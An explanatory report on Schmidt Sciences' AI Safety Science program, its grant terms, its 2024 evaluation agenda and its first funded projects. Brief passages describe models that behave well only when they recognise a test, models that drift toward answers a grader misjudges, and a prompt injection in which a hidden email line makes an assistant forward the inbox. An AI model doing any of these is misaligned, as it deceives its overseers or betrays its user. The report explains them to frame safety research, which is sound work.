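# Schmidt Sciences' AI Safety Science Program and the Time Horizon of Academic Research

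## What Schmidt Sciences is and what a research horizon means

The AI Safety Science program gives grants to researchers, most of them at universities, to study how people can test, understand and control advanced AI systems. Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that funds scientific research, started the program in 2024. Its name has changed twice. The 2024 draft agenda used the name SAFE-AI, and by 2026 Schmidt Sciences was calling the program the Science of Trustworthy AI.

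AI safety research spans very different timescales. Some researchers run experiments on the models that companies sell today and publish within months. Others develop mathematics that may matter only for machines nobody has built yet. Funders take a position between these, knowingly or not, through the length of their grants, the subjects they fund and the kind of institution they support. The question here is where Schmidt Sciences' program falls on that scale. Answering it requires some background on the funder, university grants and the word "horizon".

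### The funder

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024. According to its *FAQs*, Schmidt Sciences is a subsidiary of the couple's Fund for Strategic Innovation and has five centers: AI and Advanced Computing, Astrophysics and Space, Biosciences, Climate, and Science Systems. When they announced it, the founders said it had evolved from five years of core science work at Schmidt Futures, a broader philanthropic venture they set up in 2017 to fund science, technology and talent programs. They also named Stuart Feldman as its president and chief scientist.

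In Schmidt Sciences' *2025 Impact Report*, Feldman lists the program among the milestones of the organization's first two years and credits good science to "long-term thinking" joined with decisive action. There is also a more specific case for the program. Companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, and Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that they often have less commercial reason to fund basic safety science than to improve their products, especially when the benefits are widely spread or far off. On this view, philanthropy should pay academics and nonprofits to do the research that companies neglect.

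### How a university grant works

A foundation usually starts by publishing a call for proposals, which sets out the subjects, the funding available and the conditions. A principal investigator, typically a professor, submits a research plan and a budget, and leads the project if the foundation accepts the proposal. In Schmidt Sciences' 2026 round, staff and outside reviewers judge each proposal on its fit with the research agenda, scientific quality, likely impact, feasibility, team and cost. Projects in that round may last one to three years.

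The money then goes to the principal investigator's university, which passes shares on to any partner institutions. Companies may join a project but cannot lead one. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists graduate students, postdocs, software engineers, cloud computing and meetings among the expenses earlier grants covered. A doctorate in American computer science commonly takes five years or more, so even a three-year grant covers only part of one student's training. Postdocs, who already hold a doctorate, work on contracts of a few years.

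Universities also have costs that no single project causes, such as buildings, accounting and legal staff, which funders call indirect costs or overhead. Schmidt Sciences covers them only if the award agreement allows it, and only up to 10% of the total award, or $100,000 of a $1 million grant. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* sets a slightly lower limit for universities, 10% of direct costs. On a $110 grant, that allows $10 of overhead, compared with $11 under the Schmidt rule. Government grants cover more overhead. NIH (2025), the US medical research agency, reported spending about $26 billion on direct costs and $9 billion on overhead in fiscal 2023, so overhead took roughly 26 cents of each grant dollar. A low cap leaves more of a grant for the research itself, but the university has to cover the rest of its shared costs from other sources.

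Schmidt Sciences pays for a multi-year project as a series of one-year gifts or grants, so in a three-year award the first year is assured and the other two are only expected. Later payments depend on the team's progress against the goals in its proposal, as described in its annual reports. Some universities cannot hire a postdoc for several years on that basis, and Schmidt Sciences says it can pay more up front where the law or university rules require it (French law is its example). The organization presents the arrangement as flexibility, and it may cause few problems for an experimental group. It would be harder on a mathematician who spends two years on a proof that fails until the last month, because the first annual report would have little progress to show.

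### The systems under study

Most of the program's projects concern large language models. A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. They increasingly set up these models as agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

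An evaluation is a procedure for measuring what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. A benchmark is a common kind of evaluation with a fixed set of test tasks and a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and a misaligned system reliably pursues something else.

Alignment is hard to measure because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats evaluations that still work on such models as a priority. It also says that the abilities and use of AI systems are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure and manage the risks. The models a slow research project set out to study may therefore have been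 replaced by the time it finishes.

### Three lengths of time

"Horizon" can refer to at least three lengths of time in discussions of research funding. Grant length is how long a funded project runs. Time to payoff is how long it takes from the start of the research until its results make deployed AI systems safer. Durability is how long a result stays valid as models change.

A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a university group receives an 18-month grant to study the margin of error in safety benchmarks. One benchmark contains 1,000 harmful requests, and a model refuses 70% of them. The usual formula treats each request as an independent trial and gives a 95% margin of about plus or minus 2.8 percentage points. But the requests come in 100 families, each containing ten wordings of the same request. A model that refuses one wording tends to refuse the others,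 so the 1,000 answers contain less information than 1,000 independent answers would.

The group borrows a correction from survey statistics, which multiplies the variance of the score by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of requests in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The margin of error grows by the square root of that, to about 6.7 points. A developer who was about to declare a new model safer on the strength of a small lead would now have to test further.

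The grant lasted 18 months. Within weeks of publication, developers could be using the wider margin to decide what to release. Because the formula doesn't depend on how the model works, it will still hold in ten years for whatever systems people are testing then, provided that the requests still come in families of this kind. If the group had spent those 18 months cataloging which rewordings get past three current chatbots, the catalog would have been useful just as quickly, but it would have lost most of its value once companies replaced those chatbots.

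Only grant length can be checked, because the award letter states it. Time to payoff and durability are forecasts, and researchers have an incentive to be optimistic about both. Schmidt Sciences explicitly aims for durability, seeking approaches "resistant to obsolescence from fast-evolving technology". Whether the program gets them depends on the projects it chooses, and grant length gives little information about that.

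### Two poles of safety research

Near-term empirical work means experiments on existing models that should give usable results within about two years. One example is in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it produces an answer. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described an interpretability team's move to tasks that researchers can test on today's models and that stand in for important safety problems. The talk's first case study is work by the AI company Anthropic on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such research bears directly on a product that people are using, but researchers may have to repeat it for the next model.

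Long-horizon theoretical work is mathematical or conceptual research whose use may be many years away or depend on systems that do not yet exist. For example, in 2022 Schmidt Futures supported research on probabilistic programming by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Provable safety was among the research's goals. In a probabilistic program, the programmer states assumptions about uncertain things explicitly, and the program calculates from them how likely each conclusion is. Because every part has a stated meaning, a mathematician can hope to prove that the program will never act in certain ways. Such a proof would cover every situation that meets its assumptions, including those that no tester thought of. Today's leading AI systems are built on neural networks, whose billions of numerical settings come from training and have no stated meaning.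 The research therefore cannot make those systems provably safe until someone can prove useful things about neural networks or developers build their systems differently.

Plenty of research falls between the two. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, whose project Schmidt Sciences (2024) announced in December of that year, looks for ways to put an upper limit on the probability of rare bad behavior that testing may miss. Testing alone falls short because, after n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean trials, it could be 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures a day in a system that answers a billion requests daily. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion would take about three billion clean trials, all representative of real use. A better method has to extract more information from each trial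 or use information from inside the model. The problem is mathematical, but models already in use need a solution, and a general one could still apply after those models are replaced.

### AI2050: a distant question and short grants

Russell and Grosse both received their money through AI2050, a fellowship that the Schmidts began in 2022, before Schmidt Sciences existed. Eric Schmidt conceived it with James Manyika, then an adviser to Schmidt Futures and later a senior vice president at Google. The Schmidts committed $125 million over five years. Every fellow starts from the same question: "It's 2050. AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society. What happened?" A working list of hard problems in AI guides the choice of projects.

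The question was about a date 28 years away, but the first awards were far shorter. When Schmidt Sciences (2024) named 19 early-career fellows in March 2024, each could receive up to $300,000 for a two-year project. The 25 fellows named that December shared up to $12 million, also over two years. Awards then lengthened to three years, with $18 million for the 28 fellows of 2025, according to University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researcher awarded Schmidt Sciences fellowship to ensure AI benefits society*. The 2026 cohort has six senior and 22 early-career fellows, who will receive up to $16 million over three years, or at most about $570,000 each on average, according to Kohlhaas (2026) in *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*.

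So a funder can attach short grants to a distant question, and AI2050 has done it for five cohorts. The date in the question does little to determine when any one project will be useful. Among the 2026 fellows, Alex Damian works on the mathematical foundations of deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks (Moore and Halpern, 2026, *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*). According to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, Francis Bach will build an outside check on AI systems that judges whether the evidence supports an action or the system should defer. Developers could use Bach's check soon after it works, but it is much harder to predict when they could use Damian's mathematics.

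A fellowship also supports a researcher's career, which can outlast any project. Jacob Steinhardt, an early-career fellow in the March 2024 cohort, co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Outsiders can't tell how much the fellowship contributed to that, and the larger bet won't be settled for another 24 years.

AI2050 selects people and lets them work on a wide range of topics, from drug discovery to the ethics of AI. The AI Safety Science program began with a narrower draft agenda, dated September 2024, on the science of evaluating AI.

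## September 2024: a research agenda for the science of evaluating AI

The program's five-page draft agenda is Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), short for Safety Assurance through Fundamental Science in Emerging AI. It covers the most advanced language models, agents working alone or in groups, and models that handle speech, images or video as well as text. Schmidt Sciences expected to revise the agenda regularly. The organization acknowledged that researchers had no agreed list of safety properties to test for. It loosely defined AI safety as dealing with behavior that might cause harm and with ways to prevent it.

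Most of the agenda covers basic research on testing. A shorter applied part covers new benchmarks for accuracy, privacy, deception and other qualities that were limiting the use of language models in fields such as education and healthcare. Schmidt Sciences hoped that building those benchmarks would reveal problems for the basic researchers to study.

### The trouble with benchmarks

By 2024 researchers had plenty of safety benchmarks, but Schmidt Sciences complained that the scientific basis for their design was rarely clear and that improved models were quickly surpassing them. As a result, nobody had a clear way to know whether a language model was safe.

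Suppose a team collects 500 harmful requests from internet forums and finds that a model refuses 95% of them. Unless the team knows how those 500 relate to the requests users will make, it can't use that result to predict how often the model will refuse harmful requests next month. If every new model refuses 99% of the 500 a year later, the test no longer distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

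The agenda therefore opens with two questions. How can researchers build principled benchmarks based on an understanding of how AI systems are designed, trained and used? And how can they keep their methods from going out of date as the technology changes?

The program's aim of durability dates from this agenda and is the closest thing in it to a position on time horizons. Schmidt Sciences wanted durable methods more than durable tests. Any particular set of questions will become less useful as models improve or as the answers leak into training data, but a procedure for writing new questions, or for calculating how far to trust a score, could outlast many such sets. Schmidt Sciences hoped to find these procedures by working out the principles that connect a model's data, training and later behavior.

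That is a bet that some principles will hold while the products change. The bet soon looked riskier. Six months later, Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) called for swift work on reasoning models because the program expected them to fail in new ways.

### Assurance, and what a proof can cover

The agenda has nine research questions in three groups. The group on assurance is about what would justify confidence in a system's behavior. Schmidt Sciences wanted to know whether statistics, theoretical computer science or metrology (the science of measurement) could be used to quantify that confidence. It noted that researchers could already guarantee simple properties of AI systems, but not complex safety properties.

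Its example of a simple guarantee came from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). An attacker can usually make a neural network misclassify an image by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers had proposed many defenses, but stronger attacks had defeated most of them. Cohen and colleagues wanted a defense backed by a proof.

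Their method starts with any image classifier. Instead of classifying an image once, the user makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. This procedure is the "smoothed" classifier. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Then no change to the image smaller than

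R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the noise is σ = 0.5, and 90% of noisy copies are classified as "dog" and 10% as "wolf". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An attack of that size could change a single pixel value by about 163 steps on the usual 255-step scale, or a thousand values by about five steps each. Any smaller attack leaves the answer at "dog".

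Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The proof finds the classifier that would lose the most "dog" answers from this shift, among all those that label 90% of the original cloud "dog". Cohen and colleagues showed that this worst case is a classifier with a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, a shift of size d reduces the share of "dog" answers from 90% to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). The share is still 61% at d = 0.5 and reaches 50% only at d = 0.64. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of the network's internals. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from those two probabilities alone.

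The guarantee requires extra computing and covers fewer images as the radius grows. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in which a classifier must choose among 1,000 categories. At one noise setting, the smoothed classifier labeled 67% of the test images correctly, but only 49% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With heavier noise, it labeled 12% correctly with a certified radius of at least 3. Each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies of the image and 110 seconds of computing. Because the user estimates pA from a sample, each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

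The theorem is a mathematical result, so it will hold even for classifiers that nobody has invented yet, but it is hard to extend to a property like honesty. It guarantees that an answer stays the same near one particular input, so a model that gives the same false answer to every slight variation of a question would pass. It also depends on a useful measure of distance. Images with similar pixel values look alike, but adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny change that should reverse the answer, while a complete rewording should leave it unchanged.

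Honesty is also harder to define than the correct label for a picture, since it depends on the information the model has and how the listener will interpret its words. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), which came out of a University of Pennsylvania workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others in the field, describes chatbot safety as less well-defined and dependent on context. Researchers can't prove that a model has such a property until someone defines it mathematically.

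This was still the position in 2026, when Schmidt Sciences wrote in *The Science of Trustworthy AI* that "we lack a scientific understanding of what makes AI systems trustworthy." The program has funded a project on conformal methods, which give a looser kind of guarantee. In a typical version, a developer uses a sample of cases with known answers to set a cutoff, so that the error rate on new cases of the same kind stays below a chosen limit. The method needs no measure of distance between sentences, but the limit holds only on average and only while real use resembles the sample. Schmidt Sciences lists distribution shift, where real use differs from test conditions, among the places where today's evaluations often fail.

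### Contamination

A guarantee based on test scores is unreliable if the model was trained on the test. Much of a language model's training text comes from the internet, so published benchmarks can end up in it. Developers commonly remove training documents that share long strings of words with a benchmark, but this can miss paraphrases and translations. Schmidt Sciences asked how researchers could detect such contamination and how they could design tests that measure an underlying ability instead of earlier exposure.

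One way to find out how much exposure matters is to write a new version of the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. People wrote all 1,205 problems in the new version, GSM1k, without help from a language model, working from three sample problems and a required number of steps.

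The new problems had to be as hard as the old ones, so that greater difficulty could not explain a lower score. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 survived this step and 1,375 passed a final audit. The team then removed more problems until the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, because models do worse with big numbers.

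Several checks suggested that the new problems matched the old ones well. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by guessing. Given 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two models that predated GSM8k's publication, and so could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

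Later models often scored lower on the new problems, by up to 8%. The Phi and Mistral families showed this gap at almost every model size. Such a gap can reverse a ranking. If one model scores 80% on the old test and 74% on the new one, and another scores 77% on both, a customer relying on the published benchmark would buy the weaker model.

Schmidt Sciences cited this work to show that better scores can come simply from memorization. But Zhang and colleagues found little or no gap in the most advanced models, which the program cared most about, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Even Phi-2, which dropped 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. The developers of the leading models may have filtered their data more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that a sufficiently capable model learns to do the arithmetic whether or not it has seen the test. They pointed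 out that among Mistral's models, only the largest had no gap, and it seemed unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone.

Memorization did not account for the whole gap in the weaker models either. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that gave the GSM8k problems higher probabilities tended to show larger gaps, but there were exceptions. One of the models with the largest gaps gave the problems a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models, whose training data contained a few of the problems, had almost no gap. Developers can fit a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, for example by training it on similar problems or by releasing whichever version scores best.

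Zhang and colleagues kept the new test private so that it would not also leak. They promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest because they expected school arithmetic to be too easy for new models by then. Leading models already had reported scores above 95% on the original in mid-2024. The method of writing a matched copy, checking the match and comparing the scores can be reused, but it takes a great deal of human labor each time. Software that changes the numbers in existing problems takes far less labor, but it produces only small variations on the same questions.

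In 2026, Schmidt Sciences still described many tests as brittle or easy to "train to". The program's funded projects include one on detecting contamination inside the network and another on what should count as contamination. The definition matters because practicing on similar problems is also a legitimate way for a model or a student to learn. Researchers can now measure the gap on a given test, but they have no settled way to decide how much of it to count as contamination.

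### From one model to the next

Companies release so many models that a test result has little value if it applies only to the model tested. Schmidt Sciences therefore included questions on generalizability in the agenda, asking whether findings on small or openly available models carry over to the largest ones, and whether findings on current models carry over to future ones. These questions matter especially to universities, which can rarely train or look inside the largest models.

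Companies make such forecasts with scaling laws. They train a series of small models with increasing amounts of computation, plot the results and extend the curve. This requires paying to train the whole series, and the curve applies only to models built the same way. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) instead used about 100 models that others had already made public, without training any new ones.

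The obstacle is that developers use different data and methods, so the same amount of computation produces more ability in one family of models than in another. Ruan and colleagues got around this by putting ability between computation and performance. They took the models' scores on standard benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that boils many related scores down to a few numbers. A handful of numbers captured nearly all the differences between models. With just one such number, S, the approach comes down to two equations:

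S = θ log C + ν

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βS

Here C is the computation used in training and p is the success rate on some harder task. The parameters θ and ν vary between model families because some developers use computation more efficiently. The parameters α and β depend only on the task, so data from models by different developers can be used to estimate them.

An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose α = −3 and β = 1. Models with S = −1 and S = 0 succeed 2% and 5% of the time, and a researcher who looked only at these might conclude that language models can't do the task. At S = 1 and S = 2, the rates are 12% and 27%. A straight line through those two points predicts 57% at S = 4, but the equation gives 73%. An ability that seems to appear suddenly in a large model may have been improving gradually in smaller models, where the curve is nearly flat.

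Ruan and colleagues found that several supposedly sudden abilities followed smooth curves of this shape, and that they could predict these abilities from the performance of weaker models. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, and how much models would gain from techniques such as writing out their reasoning.

All of these predictions are about ability. Schmidt Sciences wanted to know whether scaling laws could support confident forecasts about safety, which is harder to predict. Whether a model refuses a dangerous request depends heavily on the training its developer adds at the end, so two models with the same S can behave in opposite ways. The curve could also bend unexpectedly if stronger models began to recognize tests, because their scores would then reflect an ability the weaker models lacked.

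The answer in 2026 was still mostly no. According to Schmidt Sciences, safety measures do not generalize reliably across model families, settings or levels of capability, and one of the program's projects is looking for scaling laws that cover safety interventions as well as size. Reasoning models have also complicated the forecasts of ability, because their performance depends on how much computation they use while answering, and C includes only the computation used in training. This change may weaken the link between training and benchmark scores more than the link between those scores and performance on harder tasks.

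The same group also includes a question about systems of several agents, which can be unsafe even if each agent is safe. For example, ten purchasing agents that may each approve up to $1,000 could together approve a $10,000 order that no person has reviewed, even if each agent is proven to respect its limit. Another question is about relative ratings such as Elo, a system borrowed from chess that scores models by how often they win comparisons. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, but a buyer can't tell from that whether either model is safe enough to use. Schmidt Sciences also pointed out that each comparison reduces two very complex objects to a single bit of information.

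### Automated testing

The last group of questions follows from the belief that AI systems are too large, too varied and too changeable for people to test by hand. Schmidt Sciences asked for sandboxes, sealed-off environments where an agent can do almost anything without consequences. A sandbox must also resemble the place where the agent will work, which is especially hard when that place is the open internet. The longer-term ambition was a fully automated system for testing language models.

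Automation usually means that one language model grades another, and graders make mistakes. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful. The grader catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 2.9% of all answers, nearly three times the true rate, and two flags in three will be false. If a researcher knows both error rates, a short formula recovers the truth:

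true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

With these numbers, the correction gives (0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), or 1%. The method is old and works for any grader whose error rates stay constant. Schmidt Sciences was worried about graders whose error rates change. When a developer trains a model to score well with a particular grader, the model tends to shift towards answers the grader misjudges, and the error rates measured earlier no longer apply. The agenda therefore includes the question of how to make graders robust to this kind of training.

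### What the agenda left out

Schmidt Sciences ruled out five kinds of research "at this point" and promised to revisit the list.

| Excluded subject | Schmidt Sciences' reason |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its failures), whether by people or software | Valuable engineering, but not basic science |
| Socio-technical research, including ethics, policy and governance | Hugely important, but a matter for separate grants |
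| Conventional formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets an exact specification) | Doubtful that it could yet establish important properties of the largest models; a British agency planned to fund it |
| New methods for making models safer, such as better fine-tuning or removing dangerous knowledge | More relevant to later stages, though some would follow naturally from the research on testing |
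| Catastrophic risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and resource acquisition | None |

The exclusions remove work from both ends of the timescale. Red-teaming and new safety methods bring benefits soonest, since a developer can fix a newly discovered weakness within days, and much of that work is soon outdated. Formal verification is at the long end, for the same reason as Stuart Russell's research on provable safety. The British agency was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) had set out a program for building safety in by design. Self-proliferation, in which a model copies itself to other computers, was also mostly a concern about future systems in 2024.

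That leaves methods that researchers could try on existing models and that might still be useful for later ones. Schmidt Sciences excluded formal verification but made an exception for one form of it, certified robustness, which is the field of Cohen and colleagues. It also did not apply the exclusions strictly when it chose projects. The first grants included one for measuring how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks and another for a test environment with red-teaming algorithms (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety Science Program*). Later calls dropped some of the exclusions.

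### Should catastrophic risk have been on the list?

Schmidt Sciences gave no reason for leaving out catastrophic risk, but it may have wanted to avoid duplicating the work of the AI Safety Fund. It already supported that fund of more than $10 million, whose other backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. UCSC's *Open Call Meridian Institute AI Safety Fund Awards* (2024) records that the fund invited proposals on biosecurity and cybersecurity in December 2024.

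Universities are also an awkward place for some of this work. To test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, experts have to write down dangerous knowledge and keep it secret, whereas academics build their careers on publishing. A good general method should also carry over to other subjects. For example, a way of detecting contamination in arithmetic tests could work on virology tests too, without the program paying for a virology test.

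But general methods don't always carry over to tests for catastrophic capabilities. An ordinary safety test measures how often a model misbehaves, while these tests have to show that a model can't do something even when a skilled and determined person tries to make it. If the model fails, the tester may have prompted it badly. More trials of the same kind won't rule this out, and researchers can't compare their forecasts with a record of real catastrophes. The agenda was meant for basic scientific problems about testing like these.

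They were also urgent. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. A popular approach was for developers to promise specific precautions, such as pausing training, if a model crossed a capability threshold. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, argued that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role these promises gave them. Schmidt Sciences had noticed part of this problem. One of its questions was how to set capability thresholds, which it said companies did "only by intuition", citing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. The thresholds in that policy concern catastrophic risks, so a researcher who took up the question where companies most needed an answer would have been working on an excluded subject.

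The division of labor therefore makes sense for biology, where the tests require special expertise and secrecy. It is less convincing for self-proliferation and resource acquisition, which the AI Safety Fund's December call did not cover, and for the general problem of showing what a model cannot do.

A few months later, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, which closed to most applicants in April 2025, offered about $40 million for technical safety research. It focused mainly on the possibility that powerful AI systems would pursue goals of their own, and covered red-teaming exercises, new safety techniques and theory. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that fundamental research often takes many years or even decades to become useful, but was willing to fund some anyway. Schmidt Sciences had chosen a narrower range of subjects, so the time its research would take to become useful was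 likely to vary less.

### The missing terms of the 2024 call

Open Philanthropy also listed a "SAFE-AI RFP" (request for proposals) among other funding sources for safety researchers, which suggests that Schmidt Sciences had published a call rather than relying only on invitations. The terms of that call are hard to find. Neither the agenda nor Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), which announced the program's 27 chosen projects, gives an award size, project length or application rules.

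The $10 million total averages about $370,000 per project. Three researchers at Ohio State University, Huan Sun, Yu Su and Zhiqiang Lin, received a larger award of $500,000, according to *Event Recap* (2026) from TDAI, the university's data analytics institute. The next call, in March 2025, offered up to $500,000 for 12 to 18 months, but it was on a different subject. It is unclear how long the first projects had to produce results on the agenda's questions.

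## February 2025: the first 27 projects

On February 11, 2025, Schmidt Sciences announced the first 27 projects of the AI Safety Science program, which would share $10 million. Grantees would also get computing from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models. The program planned to hold a meeting in California later that year for grantees and organizations interested in AI safety, and to issue more calls for proposals.

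Schmidt Sciences gave two main reasons for the program. Michael Belinsky, who led it, said that philanthropy, AI companies and governments were all underfunding the science of AI safety. The organization also thought the field made too little use of academics, who lacked the resources to contribute. The computing and model access were meant to help them do so.

According to the announcement, the program would support "long-term research", and its first projects would develop "concrete, implementable technical methods" for testing language models. These aims can conflict, and the size of the grants favored the second. The average grant was about $370,000. If a university keeps 10% for overhead and a doctoral student or postdoc costs $100,000 a year, that would pay for one researcher for a little over three years, or three for just over a year.

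### The grantees

The announcement named three grantees. Yoshua Bengio of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and sits on OpenAI's board. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. The selection suggests that the program was not looking for people who agreed about where AI is heading.

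Granted AI, a commercial grants directory that reproduces the program's web page, lists the investigators for 25 of the projects. Carnegie Mellon, Princeton and Stanford lead three each. Six projects are based wholly or partly outside the United States, in Canada, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Only one project has no academic partner. Many of these groups were already prominent in machine learning, so they had students and software in place and could start quickly. Funding established groups helps when projects are short, but it does less to bring new people into the field.

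### What the titles cover

The grouping below sorts Schmidt Sciences' list by project title alone. The groups are not Schmidt Sciences' own, and several projects could go in more than one row.

| Main subject | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement and benchmarks | 10 | What counts as contamination; a toolkit for creating benchmarks |
| Behavior of agents and groups of agents | 9 | Long-term safety behavior of agents; privacy risks in multi-agent systems |
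| Mechanisms inside models | 3 | Why attacks transfer between models; detecting contamination inside the network |
| Mitigations | 3 | Prompt-injection defenses; eliminating harmful capabilities |
| Statistical or formal guarantees | 2 | Conformal safety assurance; formal verification of software |

Measurement is the largest group, as the 2024 agenda would suggest. More surprisingly, 12 of the 27 titles mention agents, including some in the measurement row. Five of those 12 mention systems of several agents, which the agenda had covered mainly through a single question. Agents were just starting to come into wide use in early 2025, so these projects were aimed perhaps a year or two ahead of the market.

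### Projects near the limits of the agenda

One of the projects, "Formal Verification of Software", is about verifying the computer code that models write. Proofs about programs are already feasible because each line of a program has a defined meaning. Schmidt Sciences had excluded conventional formal verification in its agenda five months earlier, but its doubts were about proofs for the models themselves.

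The grantee is Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that had only two staff when it introduced itself to other safety researchers. *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* (2025), by Atlas's head, Evan Miyazono, argues that too few specialists can do such verification and that AI could soon fill the gap. Specifications are also easy to get wrong. If a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in ascending order, code that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. According to Schmidt Sciences' profile of Miyazono, Atlas would build an AI tool to generate, review and validate specifications, which would help test the accuracy of models that write code.

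This project is also one of the few clues to how long the first grants ran. In *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2025) reported a grant to prototype tools for generating and validating specifications, starting with cryptography, and said Atlas had hired someone for "the 10-month period of the grant". The update does not name the funder and describes the grant as not yet announced, but the work matches the Schmidt project. If this was the Schmidt grant, it was shorter than any the program offered in its next call. But a grant to a tiny nonprofit for a prototype may not be typical of the other 26.

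The project on cyberattacks, led by Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois, is harder to reconcile with the agenda's exclusion of cybersecurity. The program may have funded it because cyberattacks are convenient for studying evaluation itself. An attack on a test server either works or fails, so researchers can score an agent without arguing over what counts as harm. The agenda was also only a draft, so the reviewers may have been willing to fund a strong proposal that didn't strictly fit it.

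Bo Li, also at Illinois, leads the red-teaming project, which fits the agenda more easily. Adams reports that Li would focus on the basic question of what level of access to a model testers need for different levels of evaluation. For example, testers who see only a model's answers might find five kinds of failure, while testers who can also inspect its internal activity might find 20. A regulator could use such a comparison to decide how much access companies should give outside testers.

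The agenda had also postponed new safety methods. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich works on prompt injection, in which an AI system encounters text that instructs it to do something its user never wanted. For example, a hidden sentence in an email might tell an assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Tramèr's Schmidt Sciences profile describes a plan for guardrails against these attacks and a formal programming framework to standardize them. This could be consistent with the agenda if it meant to postpone methods that retrain models, because a guardrail can work from outside the model.

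That reading does not account for "Tracing and Eliminating Harmful Capabilities Across Model Generations", because removing dangerous knowledge was one of the agenda's examples of work the program would not fund. The tracing part does fit, since the agenda included the question of whether findings about one model carry over to the next. Judging by their titles, three of the projects on agents also offer defenses or mitigations, which brings the number of projects offering some kind of fix to six of 27. In practice, the program was already funding work that developers could use directly, as well as better ways of testing.

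### The projects closest to theory

Bengio's project has the most distant goal. Its title describes a guardrail for the most advanced models as a step towards a "Cautious Scientist AI". ARIA (2024) describes Bengio's research agenda of that name as a search for efficient ways to guarantee, with high assurance, that an AI system won't take harmful actions. The agenda belongs to a family of approaches defined in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Bengio wrote with David Dalrymple and others. These approaches combine a formal specification of what counts as safe, a model of how the system's actions affect the world, and a verifier that checks the actions against both. Nobody knows how to build a world model accurate enough to prove that an agent on the open internet is safe.

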